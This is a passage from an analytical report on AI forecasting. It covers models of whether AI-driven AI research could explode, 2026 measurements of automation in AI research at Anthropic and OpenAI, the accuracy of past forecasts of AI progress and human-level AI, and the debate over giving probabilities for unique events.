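- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable;
- how much AI capability rises when algorithms become more efficient.

One analysis measured capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. A 1% improvement in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points. For the feedback loop between AI capability and AI research to sustain itself, that gain must add at least 1% to research effort, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had made its research about 15% more productive.

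Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence of the real gain per point, so they made a rough comparison using a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, less than the required 15%. They concluded that the loop was probably not yet self-sustaining, though the gain per point seemed to be rising.

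Both numbers depend on uncertain estimates. With the tenfold estimate of algorithmic progress, the requirement falls from 15% to about 7%, so the 9% gain per point is enough. But the engineers' fourfold gain is probably too high. If AI only doubled research productivity, as the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers would suggest, the gain would be about 4% per point, which is below the requirement under either estimate of algorithmic progress. The conclusion therefore depends on which published estimate a forecaster chooses for each input.

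In a companion note for METR (2026), two of the economists describe the calibration as very loose and as a first draft. They are most uncertain about how much algorithmic progress speeds up as models become more capable. They found reasons why an acceleration might not last, but none strong enough to rule out a long and rapid one.

### Computing power as a bottleneck

AI systems that do research need computing power to run experiments as well as to run themselves. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of its models, and most of the rest for experiments. If experiments are essential, a million extra AI researchers without extra computing power would spend most of their time waiting to run them.

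The weight of AI labour in research effort can change the sign of *e*. Suppose AI labour has weight *s*, and experiments, which use a fixed amount of computing power, have weight 1 − *s*. Then *e* is *s* × λ − β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the model diverges in ten years when *s* is 1, because *e* is 0.1, but never diverges when *s* is 0.8, because *e* is −0.02. The weight *s* may also fall as AI labour becomes plentiful and experiments become the scarce input. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to measure how far labour can replace experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

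Some algorithms help only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that the efficiency of initial training has improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. If companies stopped building bigger computers, there might be little left to gain from better algorithms. But companies may have found these algorithms because they were scaling up, and AI researchers short of computing power might look for other kinds.

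Uneven progress can produce a burst that looks like an explosion and then stops. Suppose two stages of training each use half the computing power, and AI cuts the amount one of them uses by a factor of a hundred. The total falls only by about half, because the other stage uses as much as before. Someone who measured *e* during the burst would get a high value that no longer held a year later.

Better AI earns money that can buy more computers, which offers a way round a shortage of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this economic loop together with the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors made the model diverge within six years. Bottlenecks did not prevent this if automation spread fast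 enough, but a forecaster would have to justify that assumption separately. Cunningham and colleagues expect economic loops to be slower than research loops, and note that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

AI research could also become very fast without any of these loops sustaining itself, so a negative *e* doesn't guarantee slow progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that global human research effort grows by less than 5% a year and that the total cognitive work of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster. Once AI contributes about as much as people do, total research effort would grow much faster, even if returns were poor, for as long as companies kept adding computing power.

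### How long each round takes

The model so far treats feedback as continuous, but companies improve AI in rounds. Researchers have an idea, test it, train an AI system with it and use that system to work on the next idea. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of a round the generation time. This differs from the doubling time because one round can bring a small or a huge gain.

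If rounds cannot become shorter than some minimum, *A* never diverges, however much each round adds, because only finitely many rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. *A* can diverge only if the generation time falls towards zero so quickly that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period, and in that case a fixed gain per round is enough.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a process in 1985. Suppose that computers take two years to double in speed and that AI systems running on them then do all the work of each later doubling. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if factories need at least three months to produce new chips, no doubling can take less time than that. A thousandfold rise in speed then takes 5.25 years instead of just under four,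 a millionfold rise takes 7.75, and the speed never becomes infinite.

The feedback loops that improve AI vary widely in length. An AI can rewrite the software that manages its tools and instructions in seconds. Designing a better initial training run takes months, and replacing today's chip-making machines could take decades. The paper argues that the fast loops will soon run out of improvements if the slow ones don't advance. It predicts that growth will accelerate while automation shortens the loops, settle into a fast exponential as the loops approach their minimum length, and finally level off.

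Even with continuous feedback, faster-than-exponential growth doesn't have to diverge in finite time. The simple model assumes, for convenience, that *A* grows in proportion to a power of *A*. If *A* instead grows in proportion to *A* × log(*A*), its growth rate rises without limit, but *A* remains finite at every date. This could happen if every new AI researcher added to the total effort and also made the others slightly more productive. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would look like the start of a divergence, but *A* would never diverge if the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month.

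Even if progress never diverges, it may still be fast enough to matter for planning. If AI simply made research ten times faster, companies would make a decade of human-paced progress every year. A forecaster who wants a useful date should therefore ask when progress will reach a stated speed.

### AI in AI research in 2026

In 2026, AI companies published direct measurements of how much of their research AI does. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates work on a scale from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, where AI chooses a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without human involvement. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude worked at this level in 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude had not reached AL5 in any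 area. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages. Anthropic's own models rated the work.

The index measures how fast automation is spreading, but not *e*. A company could automate 90% of its research and speed up very little if the remaining 10% took as long as before.

Spending has grown even faster. The value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude, at the prices customers pay, grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, according to the company's stock-market filing, which Rai describes in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, according to a company chart that Willison (2026) describes.

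The pace of progress has risen much less. Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports. This is consistent with METR's November estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR measured a 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025 on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. If AI caused about 80% of that, AI alone sped up progress roughly 1.7-fold, which is less than a doubling.

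METR had access to Anthropic's records, unpublished results and staff from 12 August to 29 October. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR's 95% confidence interval for the measured speed-up ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and its overall range, which allowed for other doubts, ran from 1.3 to 3. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, some employees estimated that the latest model made them up to twelve times faster. The gap between that figure and the measured speed-up of 1.9 is a good reason to distrust surveys of how much faster people feel.

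In the simple model, one can calculate *e* from the speed-up and the rise in *A*. Suppose *A* rose fivefold over the same year. A speed-up of 1.3 would give an *e* of 0.16, and a speed-up of 3 would give 0.68. With *g* at 1, the model diverges after about six years in the first case and a year and a half in the second. Neither value of *e* describes Anthropic well, because the calculation treats the whole speed-up as feedback from better AI. The company also hired staff, added computers and handed far more of its work to Claude that year.

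People remain an obvious bottleneck. Anthropic's agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more code. This is consistent with the finding that use rose 250-fold while the pace less than doubled. The pace could therefore jump if Anthropic came to trust AI reviewers. According to the website Globaia, METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data for the following twelve months, but its view had changed several times during the work.

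### Data that could narrow *e*

Some of the missing evidence already exists inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues list what the companies could publish without much difficulty, including how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests requiring companies to report their generation times. Outsiders can't get this information from public tests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that such tests do not reveal how much AI speeds up its own development.

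A company could gather other evidence by giving randomly chosen teams more researchers or more computing power and comparing their progress. This would show how far labour can replace experiments, but it would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version that adds AI labour instead of people. They also suggest an even cheaper method, asking managers how much faster their teams would move with twice the researchers, twice the computers, or both.

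Researchers can also measure how quickly improvements become harder to find. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. The Decoder reports METR's very uncertain estimate that each further 1% gain takes people about 16 hours of work, most of it spent on ideas that fail. Six AI models that METR set to improve an already highly optimised version contributed little. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves algorithms to a robot that picks apples. Many observers think AI has so far picked only the low-hanging fruit, in which case we can infer little from its early successes about the improvements that remain.

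The value of *e* also depends on the scale used to measure *A*. If *A* grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, so the same progress has an *e* of 0 when measured by *A* and −1 when measured by log *A*. For example, chess programs have improved steadily in rating points but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent, and both descriptions are correct. A published value of *e* therefore means little without its scale, although growth that diverges on one of these two scales also diverges on the other.

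Better data might still arrive too late, because the evidence becomes clear early only if the explosion is so fast that little time is left to use it. In the simple model with *g* at 1, if *e* is 0.5, growth is 3.2 times as fast after *A* has risen tenfold. That would be easy to notice, but the tenfold rise takes 1.4 of the two years available. If *e* is 0.1, about eight years remain after the same rise, but growth is only 26% faster, compared with 5% faster if *e* is 0.02. METR's confidence interval is far too wide to distinguish these last two cases, although the explosion takes ten years in one and fifty in the other.

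Even a perfect measurement of today's *e* would not establish whether growth diverges. That depends on how returns behave at every later level of *A*, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out, and measurements over a limited range can't prove or exclude divergence without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. Such measurements are still evidence. A forecaster who saw *e* stay well below zero as automation spread from a quarter of the research to three quarters would have good reason to lower her probability of a rapid explosion.

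Whether outsiders see the evidence depends mostly on the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence as almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers move faster.

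## How past forecasts of AI have turned out

Forecasters made large errors about AI test scores only three years ahead, and nobody can yet score most of their forecasts of human-level AI. This record doesn't clearly fit the idea that transformative AI is hard to date because the underlying rates, thresholds and definitions are uncertain. If that is the reason, we would expect forecasters to have done well on clearly worded questions about the near future and badly on vague ones about the distant future.

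### Ninety-five predictions of human-level AI

The best-known study of old AI forecasts comes from Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. They sorted predictions about AI into four types:

- Timelines and outcome predictions say what AI will achieve by when. Alan Turing estimated in 1950 that computers would fool 30% of judges in his conversation test by 2000.
- Scenarios say what follows if some condition is met. One example is that human-level AI will cause mass unemployment if it is cheap to run and easy to copy.
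- Plans say that a particular method will work if someone tries it, such as scanning a human brain and simulating the scan.
- Issues and metastatements concern obstacles or the field as a whole. The physicist David Deutsch's claim that AI needs a new understanding of knowledge is one.

Armstrong and Sotala analysed the timelines, which can be checked against a date. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for roughly human-level AI. Armstrong converted each of these 95 to a single year, which required some guesswork, and used the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which describes a later version of the collection, notes that the midpoint rule puts "within about 100 years" fifty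 years earlier than "in about 100 years", though the speakers may mean much the same thing.

Predictions fifty years apart were common, even among experts. Armstrong and Sotala had expected this from psychological research on expertise. Experts do well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, but someone who predicts the first human-level AI gets no feedback until it arrives. Building human-level AI also requires insight, which is harder to predict than effort. Managers can often estimate how long a big but familiar project will take, whereas mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a famous problem. Many people in the sample derived a date from the growth of computing power, which assumes that AI requires only effort, and they often did not justify that assumption.

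About a third of the predictions in the sample put AI 16 to 25 years in the future, which gives some support to the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. A forecast of that length is convenient because it makes the forecaster's work seem relevant, with little risk of her being proved wrong during her career. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save themselves from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

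Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that no column in the public data recorded who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert intuition, including other people's. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel counted as a non-expert because he had given other reasons for his prediction, while the journalist Brad Darrach counted as an expert. I. J. Good, Hans Moravec and three others appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, confirmed the mistake and said Grace could find it only because the data were public.

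Armstrong then broke the predictions down by who had made them.

| Group | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers have tended to predict earlier dates than other AI researchers, though the samples are tiny. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and other doubtful entries from the collection, which left 65 predictions. Among those made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. This doesn't show that AGI researchers know more, because people who think AGI is close are more likely to work on it, and people with exciting views are more likely to publish them. AI Impacts found that surveys give dates about a decade later than public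 statements by similar people.

Armstrong and Sotala also compared the full sample with 15 predictions that had already failed, and saw the same pattern in how many years away the predictions placed AI. They took this as a sign that newer predictions might share the old errors. But a prediction could fail by 2012 only if it named a date before 2012, so a 1970 forecast of AI in 2060 could not be among the 15. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* makes the related point that comparing failed predictions with all predictions is different from comparing old predictions with new ones.

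Early AI researchers may have been less optimistic than their reputation suggests. The six public statements from before 1980 in the AI Impacts collection all expected AI within 30 years. But when Donald Michie surveyed 63 people for a study published in 1973, the most common answer was that adult-level machine intelligence was more than 50 years away.

### What experts and long-range forecasters got right

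Luke Muehlhauser discussed Michie's survey in a 2013 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He distrusted most surveys of AI experts because they polled people at conferences on human-level AI, which attract enthusiasts. Michie's sample was more representative, and Muehlhauser said that its respondents would have done well if human-level AI did not arrive by 2023. By most definitions it did not, so those who answered "more than 50 years" were right, but their answer was not very informative because it covers sixty years as well as several thousand.

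Experts could also be wrong when the question was clear. In 1989 David Levy asked participants in the World Computer Chess Championship when a program would beat the human world champion. Of 43 people, one named the correct year, 1997. Thirteen named earlier years, 28 named later ones (11 of them 2010 or later), and one said never. They knew the field and the threshold, and programs had improved steadily for two decades. Yet most of them misjudged the rate of improvement and did worse than Ray Kurzweil, who extended the trend in 1990 and got almost exactly the right year.

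Muehlhauser knew of no similar trend for AI in general. He concluded that nobody should be 70% confident that AI would arrive within 30 years, or 70% confident that it would take more than 100. This allows a lot of disagreement, since one person could give a 65% chance of AI by 2043 and another a 65% chance that it comes after 2113.

Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* (2019) reports that past exercises reveal little about the accuracy of long-range forecasts, mostly because of how people stated them. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is easy to check against the actual figure of about 6.1 billion. A 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is harder to check, because a program that excelled at IQ tests but could do nothing else might or might not count.

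Even precise forecasts rarely came with probabilities, so their calibration could not be checked. Hardly any exercise included a simple rule to compare the forecasts against, so Muehlhauser could not tell skilled forecasters from people who had chosen easy questions. In many cases, nobody seems to have planned to check whether the forecasts came true.

Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting avoids most of these faults. In 1988 and 1997 he asked specialists and other well-informed people how likely it was that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to borders. The last forecast period ended in 2022, and *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

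Forecasts were less accurate for events further in the future. The Brier score (where lower is better) worsened by about 0.002 for each extra year on nuclear weapons and by about 0.005 on borders. Specialists were more accurate than non-specialists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. For nuclear forecasts 25 years ahead, the fitted trend gives a score of about 0.08 for non-specialists and 0.06 for specialists. Someone who knew in advance that 12% of these countries would change status, and gave each a 12% chance, would have scored about 0.11, so people can know something useful about events 25 years away.

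Tetlock and colleagues don't claim more than that. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only three countries became declared nuclear powers. Forecasters answered in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of answers were zero. Tetlock had also picked slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a "sporting chance". A forecaster who expects little change will usually be right about borders. But transformative AI is by definition a very large change, and there are no earlier cases to show how often it happens.

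### Near-term milestones

The largest test of AI forecasts so far began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in AI and other fields. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, participants refined their forecasts over four stages, discussed them in teams and wrote down their reasons, and the institute gave prizes for good reasons. For distant questions it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This lets the institute pay participants before 2100, but it gives them an incentive to match each other's views.

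By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
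| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters expected slower progress than occurred. The experts gave the Olympiad result almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but both groups put it below 10%. The four errors are not independent, because the same improvement in language models lay behind all four outcomes, and a forecaster who underestimated it in 2022 was bound to get all of them wrong.

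These questions had clear wording and known thresholds, so the forecasters' error was in the rate of progress. Forecasters had also underestimated progress in earlier contests. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict scores on MATH and MMLU. They expected the best MATH score to reach about 13% within a year, and it reached 50%. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters were too cautious again in Steinhardt's follow-up contest for 2023, and AI experts underestimated progress by even more. In the 2022 tournament, though, the experts did better than the superforecasters, so the record doesn't show which group to trust.

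The Forecasting Research Institute's later expert panel also underestimated AI progress. It forecast a best score of 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, and AI achieved 33%. The comparison is only approximate, because the institute gives a caveat about the problem sets used for the two figures.

Participants in the 2022 tournament overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they were not too cautious about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

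Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat a rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the median did not clearly beat the rule.

The rule of extending a trend works well for slow-moving quantities, which made up much of the tournament, but it fails when the rate of change itself shifts. *The AI Risk Spectrum* recounts that scores on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract visual puzzles, rose from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, and many people expected meaningful progress to take years. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 76%.

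### A scenario and some moving dates

The scenario *AI 2027* erred in the other direction at first. It predicted that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by mid-2025, but the best models were still at about 75% in August. When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that measured quantities had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on track. At that pace, an event that the scenario placed two years after publication would take just over three years.

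The grade is useful because the scenario gave numbers and dates that others could check. But it covers less than one year, and the group was judging its own work. It is also easier to call a description of how companies use AI "on track" than a test score. The year's results provide little evidence about the part of the scenario in which AI takes over AI research, because the pace of that part depends on feedback that was still weak in 2025.

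The forecasters moved their dates later during 2025. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post from early 2026, puts Eli Lifland's median date for AGI at 2031 as of April 2025, 2033 as of July and 2035 as of November. The July change came partly from corrections to the group's model and partly from a METR experiment in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. By November 2026 the group thought a superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027. This milestone differs from AGI, but the forecasts had clearly reversed direction. Daniel Kokotajlo's median has moved much further over a longer period, and the AI Futures Project reports that it was 2070 in 2018.

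Metaculus forecasts for AGI also moved a lot, coming many years closer between 2021 and 2023. Sarma and colleagues describe a total shift from about 50 years away to about five. According to Hadshar, the median at the end of October 2022 was 2028 for "weakly general AI" and 2040 for the stronger version. By July 2026, the forecast for the stronger version was October 2032, eight years earlier. The forecast for the weaker version was August 2028, the same year as in October 2022, after moving later between 2025 and 2026.

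A forecast date can move later even if AI progresses as fast as expected. If an event has the same chance of happening every year, its median date moves a year later for each year in which it doesn't happen. The date also depends on how the question is worded. The Metaculus question requires a single system to pass every test on a list, and the tournament had a similar question about "advanced AI". One of the tournament's tests was learning the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. An AI company has little reason to train its best model on a 1980s video game, so a model could do original mathematics while such a question remained open.

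Revisions to a forecast can reveal a bias before the event occurs. If forecasters use all the evidence they have, nobody should be able to predict whether they will next move their date earlier or later. Metaculus forecasters repeatedly moved their dates earlier from 2021 to 2023, which suggests that they reacted too slowly to new evidence. But well-informed forecasters would have made the same revisions if they had been surprised several times in a row, and one run of revisions isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

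### Biased or out of their depth

This record may show that forecasters underestimate AI and can correct for it. The benchmark results support this interpretation, since nearly all the errors were underestimates. But the questions may instead have been too hard, in which case forecasters have no stable error to correct.

The first reading suggests correcting the forecasts upward. The superforecasters gave the four AI outcomes in the table an average probability of about 10%. Multiplying their odds by nine would have raised a 10% forecast to 50%, which is a modest correction given that all four outcomes happened. They also gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, which the same correction raises to about 8%. The AI experts gave the four outcomes an average of about 25%, so multiplying their odds by three is enough to reach 50%. That raises their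 9% forecast for Bostrom's statement to about 23%.

The two groups' forecasts would still be far apart after both corrected for the bias. The size of the correction also comes from forecasts of test scores, where everybody knew which score would count. Nobody has evidence that it suits a question about AGI, where both the threshold and the rate of progress are unknown. Forecasters who know about the bias don't always escape it. Cotra had seen years of such errors when she made her time-horizon forecast in January 2026, and it was still much too conservative. The AI Futures Project expected faster progress in 2025 than occurred, so adjusting every forecast toward faster progress would have made that one worse.

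The tournament's answers about distant dates favour the second reading. The superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" was 2060. But in a survey after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance by 2070 to AGI, defined as cheap AI that fully replaces human labour or causes an equally profound change. The same survey defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year, which is narrower than the definition used elsewhere in this report. The superforecasters gave that a 3.8% chance by 2070, but gave growth above 15% from any cause only a 3% chance by 2100. The second probability should be at least as high as the first, because it covers more causes and a longer period. The experts as a whole made the same error by a wider margin, giving 16% and 10%.

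The survey had no prizes and no discussion, so carelessness may explain some of this conflict. But the AI Impacts surveys show a similar conflict between the dates for tasks and for occupations, and months of careful discussion in the tournament did not produce agreement either. The spread of median dates for advanced AI shrank by 38% among the superforecasters during the tournament but grew by 35% among the AI experts. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* argues that such long-range answers are closer to opinion polls than to forecasts, because they depend on too many uncertain steps. That is too strong as a general claim, since Tetlock's specialists beat simple rules at 25 years, but it fairly describes the tournament's answers about AGI, which changed so much with the wording of the question.

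Forecasters have shown a bias about the rate of progress on AI tests, which they can try to correct because new results arrive every few months. Forecasts of the date of AGI also contain errors from the wording of the question and the threshold for AGI, and the record of past forecasts gives no way to separate these from errors about the rate.

### Why so few long-range forecasts have resolved

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their views of the risks by 2100. Accuracy on these short-term questions therefore did not help identify whose long-term forecasts to believe.

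Direct evidence is scarce, partly because forecasts take so long to resolve and partly because few people attached probabilities to dates for AI before 2000. The resolved forecasts are also a biased sample, because until human-level AI exists, the only forecasts anyone can check are those that predicted it too early. All 15 of the resolved predictions that Armstrong and Sotala collected failed for this reason, while a forecast made in 1980 for 2050 can't yet be judged right or wrong.

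When AGI arrives, thousands of forecasts will resolve, but they will all concern one event. If it arrives in 2032, the people who predicted that year may have understood AI better than others or may have been lucky, and there will be no second arrival to help distinguish skill from luck. Tetlock could at least compare forecasts for 21 possible nuclear powers in each round.

The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030, including whether Bostrom has affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he has, the result will favour the experts' forecast by nine to one. If he has not, it will favour the superforecasters' only slightly, because they gave that outcome a 99% chance and the experts gave it 91%.

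## Saying "I don't know" or stating a probability

Nobody can yet tell from past results whose long-range forecasts of AI to trust, but governments, companies and journalists still ask for dates. Some people think a forecaster should give a probability anyway. Others think she should decline, or give something less exact than a single number. They disagree partly because some are considering what she should believe, and others what she should tell the public.

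### Apples on an unseen tree

In 2006 Yudkowsky published an edited online chat with someone he called X about the phrase "I don't know". X asked how many apples were on a tree outside that neither of them had seen, and Yudkowsky answered "10 to 1000". X thought "I don't know" would be better, because listeners might mistake the range for real knowledge. Yudkowsky replied that he had a probability for the number of apples whether he admitted it or not. He would bet one dollar to win a million that the tree had fewer than 20 apples, so he must think the chance of that is higher than about one in a million.

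On this view, people always act on some guess. Someone who says "I don't know" about cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope that future medicine can revive them) still either signs up or doesn't, and probably doesn't. Yudkowsky thought the phrase usually lets people avoid noticing that they are guessing, so they never examine the guess.

He concluded that "I don't know" is "always something to say, not to think", and he accepted saying it in some situations. If someone asked him for a stranger's name, he might say "I don't know" to mean that he knew no more than they did. But he would still know that Michael is a common name, and would use that if his life depended on the guess. An employee might say "I don't know" to stay out of trouble, though the boss would then plan without the employee's information.

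A reader of the chat gave the example of a box that almost certainly weighs between 10 and 50 pounds. "I don't know" is a fair answer to someone who asks for the weight, because the range is too wide to help, but not to someone who only needs to know whether the box is under a courier's 70-pound limit. Similarly, a forecaster whose 80% interval for AGI runs from 2028 to 2080 can't name the decade, but she can say that a plan that assumes no AGI before 2080 will probably fail.

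When Yudkowsky declined to give Baez a date in 2011, a LessWrong reader accused him of hypocrisy and cited the 2006 chat. Another reader defended him in *What To Do*, arguing that the chat was a criticism of people who refuse to assign any probability distribution, while Yudkowsky had only refused to assign a narrow one. If the evidence is thin, a wide distribution is the technical form of "I don't know". The reader recalled that Yudkowsky gave about half his planning effort to dates before 2040 and half to later ones, so he evidently had a distribution.

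This answers the charge of hypocrisy, but not Jotto999's later complaint that Yudkowsky published no probability distribution that anyone could score. In 2021 Yudkowsky called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity" and worried that any probabilities he put into words would be worse than his intuitions.

### The betting argument

Yudkowsky's million-dollar bet is an informal version of an older argument. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance to AGI by 2040 and a 40% chance to no AGI by 2040, and is willing to trade at those prices. A bookmaker buys two $100 tickets from her for $40 each, one that pays if AGI arrives by 2040 and one that pays if it doesn't. She collects $80 and pays out $100 either way, so she is certain to lose $20. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The blog post *Cooking the Dutch Books* explains that people who don't follow the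 laws of probability can face bets on which they are certain to lose.

The argument shows that her probabilities should be consistent, but not that they are accurate. She would avoid a guaranteed loss to the bookmaker with probabilities of 5% and 95%, or with 95% and 5%.

The betting argument assumes that a person will name a price and trade on either side of it, which people rarely have to do. Most decisions imply only a range of probabilities. If an AI company secures its models because a theft would cost twenty times as much as the security, this shows only that its managers put the probability of theft above 5%, which could mean 10% or 90%. Someone could work out their probability only by watching them make many decisions with different stakes, so it is an exaggeration to say that every action implies a specific probability.

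Another problem is which probability to give when someone knows nothing. Yudkowsky would use an "ignorance prior", which spreads probability evenly over all the possibilities. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, would give 50% to a claim he knew nothing about, though he adds that people do know relevant things about AI.

A forecaster can't work out the probability that AGI will arrive by a given date from ignorance alone. If she gave 50% to AGI by 2030 and 50% to AGI by 2040 because she knew nothing about either, she would be giving it a 0% chance of arriving between those dates. Spreading the probability evenly doesn't help until she decides what to spread it over. Suppose she knows only that the wait is between one year and 100 years. If she treats every year as equally likely, the chance that the wait is ten years or less is 9%.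 If she treats a wait of one to ten years as being as likely as one of ten to 100, the chance is 50%. Both look like fair statements of ignorance, and she needs some knowledge of how technologies develop to choose between them.

### The case against using such numbers in policy

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known argument on the other side in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They object to governments relying on forecasts of human extinction from AI, though not in principle to probabilities for unique events or to companies using such probabilities. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes them a reason they can examine, and that a number isn't a reason. If two researchers announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within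 ten years, everyone would ask to see the evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways a forecaster can persuade a sceptic, and they argue that none of them works for human extinction from AI. One is to count similar cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and the estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they choose. For extinction from AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these is evidence about whether someone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

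Another way to estimate a probability is to use a theory. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but they have observed thousands of small ones and know how frequency falls with size. They can also use physics to estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has such a theory for AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider estimates based on the brain's computation far more tenuous than these.

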